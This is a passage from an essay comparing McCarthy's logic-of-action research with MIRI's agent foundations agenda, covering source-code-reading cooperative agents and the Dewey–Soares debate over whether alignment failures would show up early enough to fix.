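Neither field produced useful software quickly. The software for the Space Shuttle came in 2001, fifteen years after the Yale shooting problem. MIRI's agenda is only twelve years old, so its lack of a comparable application is not yet strong evidence of failure.

Of the work Soares and Fallenstein mention, a 2014 program by Mihály Bárász and colleagues comes closest to working software. Its agents read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some of them reliably cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and no opponent can exploit them. The demonstration works, but it applies only to agents that reason by proof about code they can read.

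The two groups would also judge software differently. For McCarthy and his successors, a program that reasoned better was a success. In agent foundations, a useful program could count as a drawback because of Dai's worry about capabilities. Soares and Fallenstein wanted tools that help with aligned systems in particular, though they admitted that their results might make intelligent systems in general easier to design.

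### When practice took another route

The builders of today's leading AI systems needed neither frame axioms nor a theory of embedded agents. Dewey thought early advanced systems would probably not be understandable in MIRI's terms, and he expected training on human judgements to be more useful. Events so far have supported his first prediction. Logics of action kept a smaller role in settings where people can write down the rules and want a proof. Agent foundations has no established use of that kind.

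A machine that learns common sense from data achieves much of McCarthy's aim without his theory. MIRI's researchers, however, wanted assurance that capable machines would be safe. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein allowed that people might build superintelligent systems from heuristics they understood poorly, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such systems. The success of training therefore does not refute their argument, though it makes a theory that applies only to cleanly designed agents less useful.

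Dewey answered that if people need the missing theory, some of the resulting failures will probably appear in earlier and weaker systems, and researchers can then work out what they lack. He accepted that some kinds of failure would appear only in very capable systems. He and Soares disagreed about whether the failures would appear early enough for researchers to respond. Soares thought that methods for directing a system's reasoning at the right problems would be particularly hard to improvise late in development.
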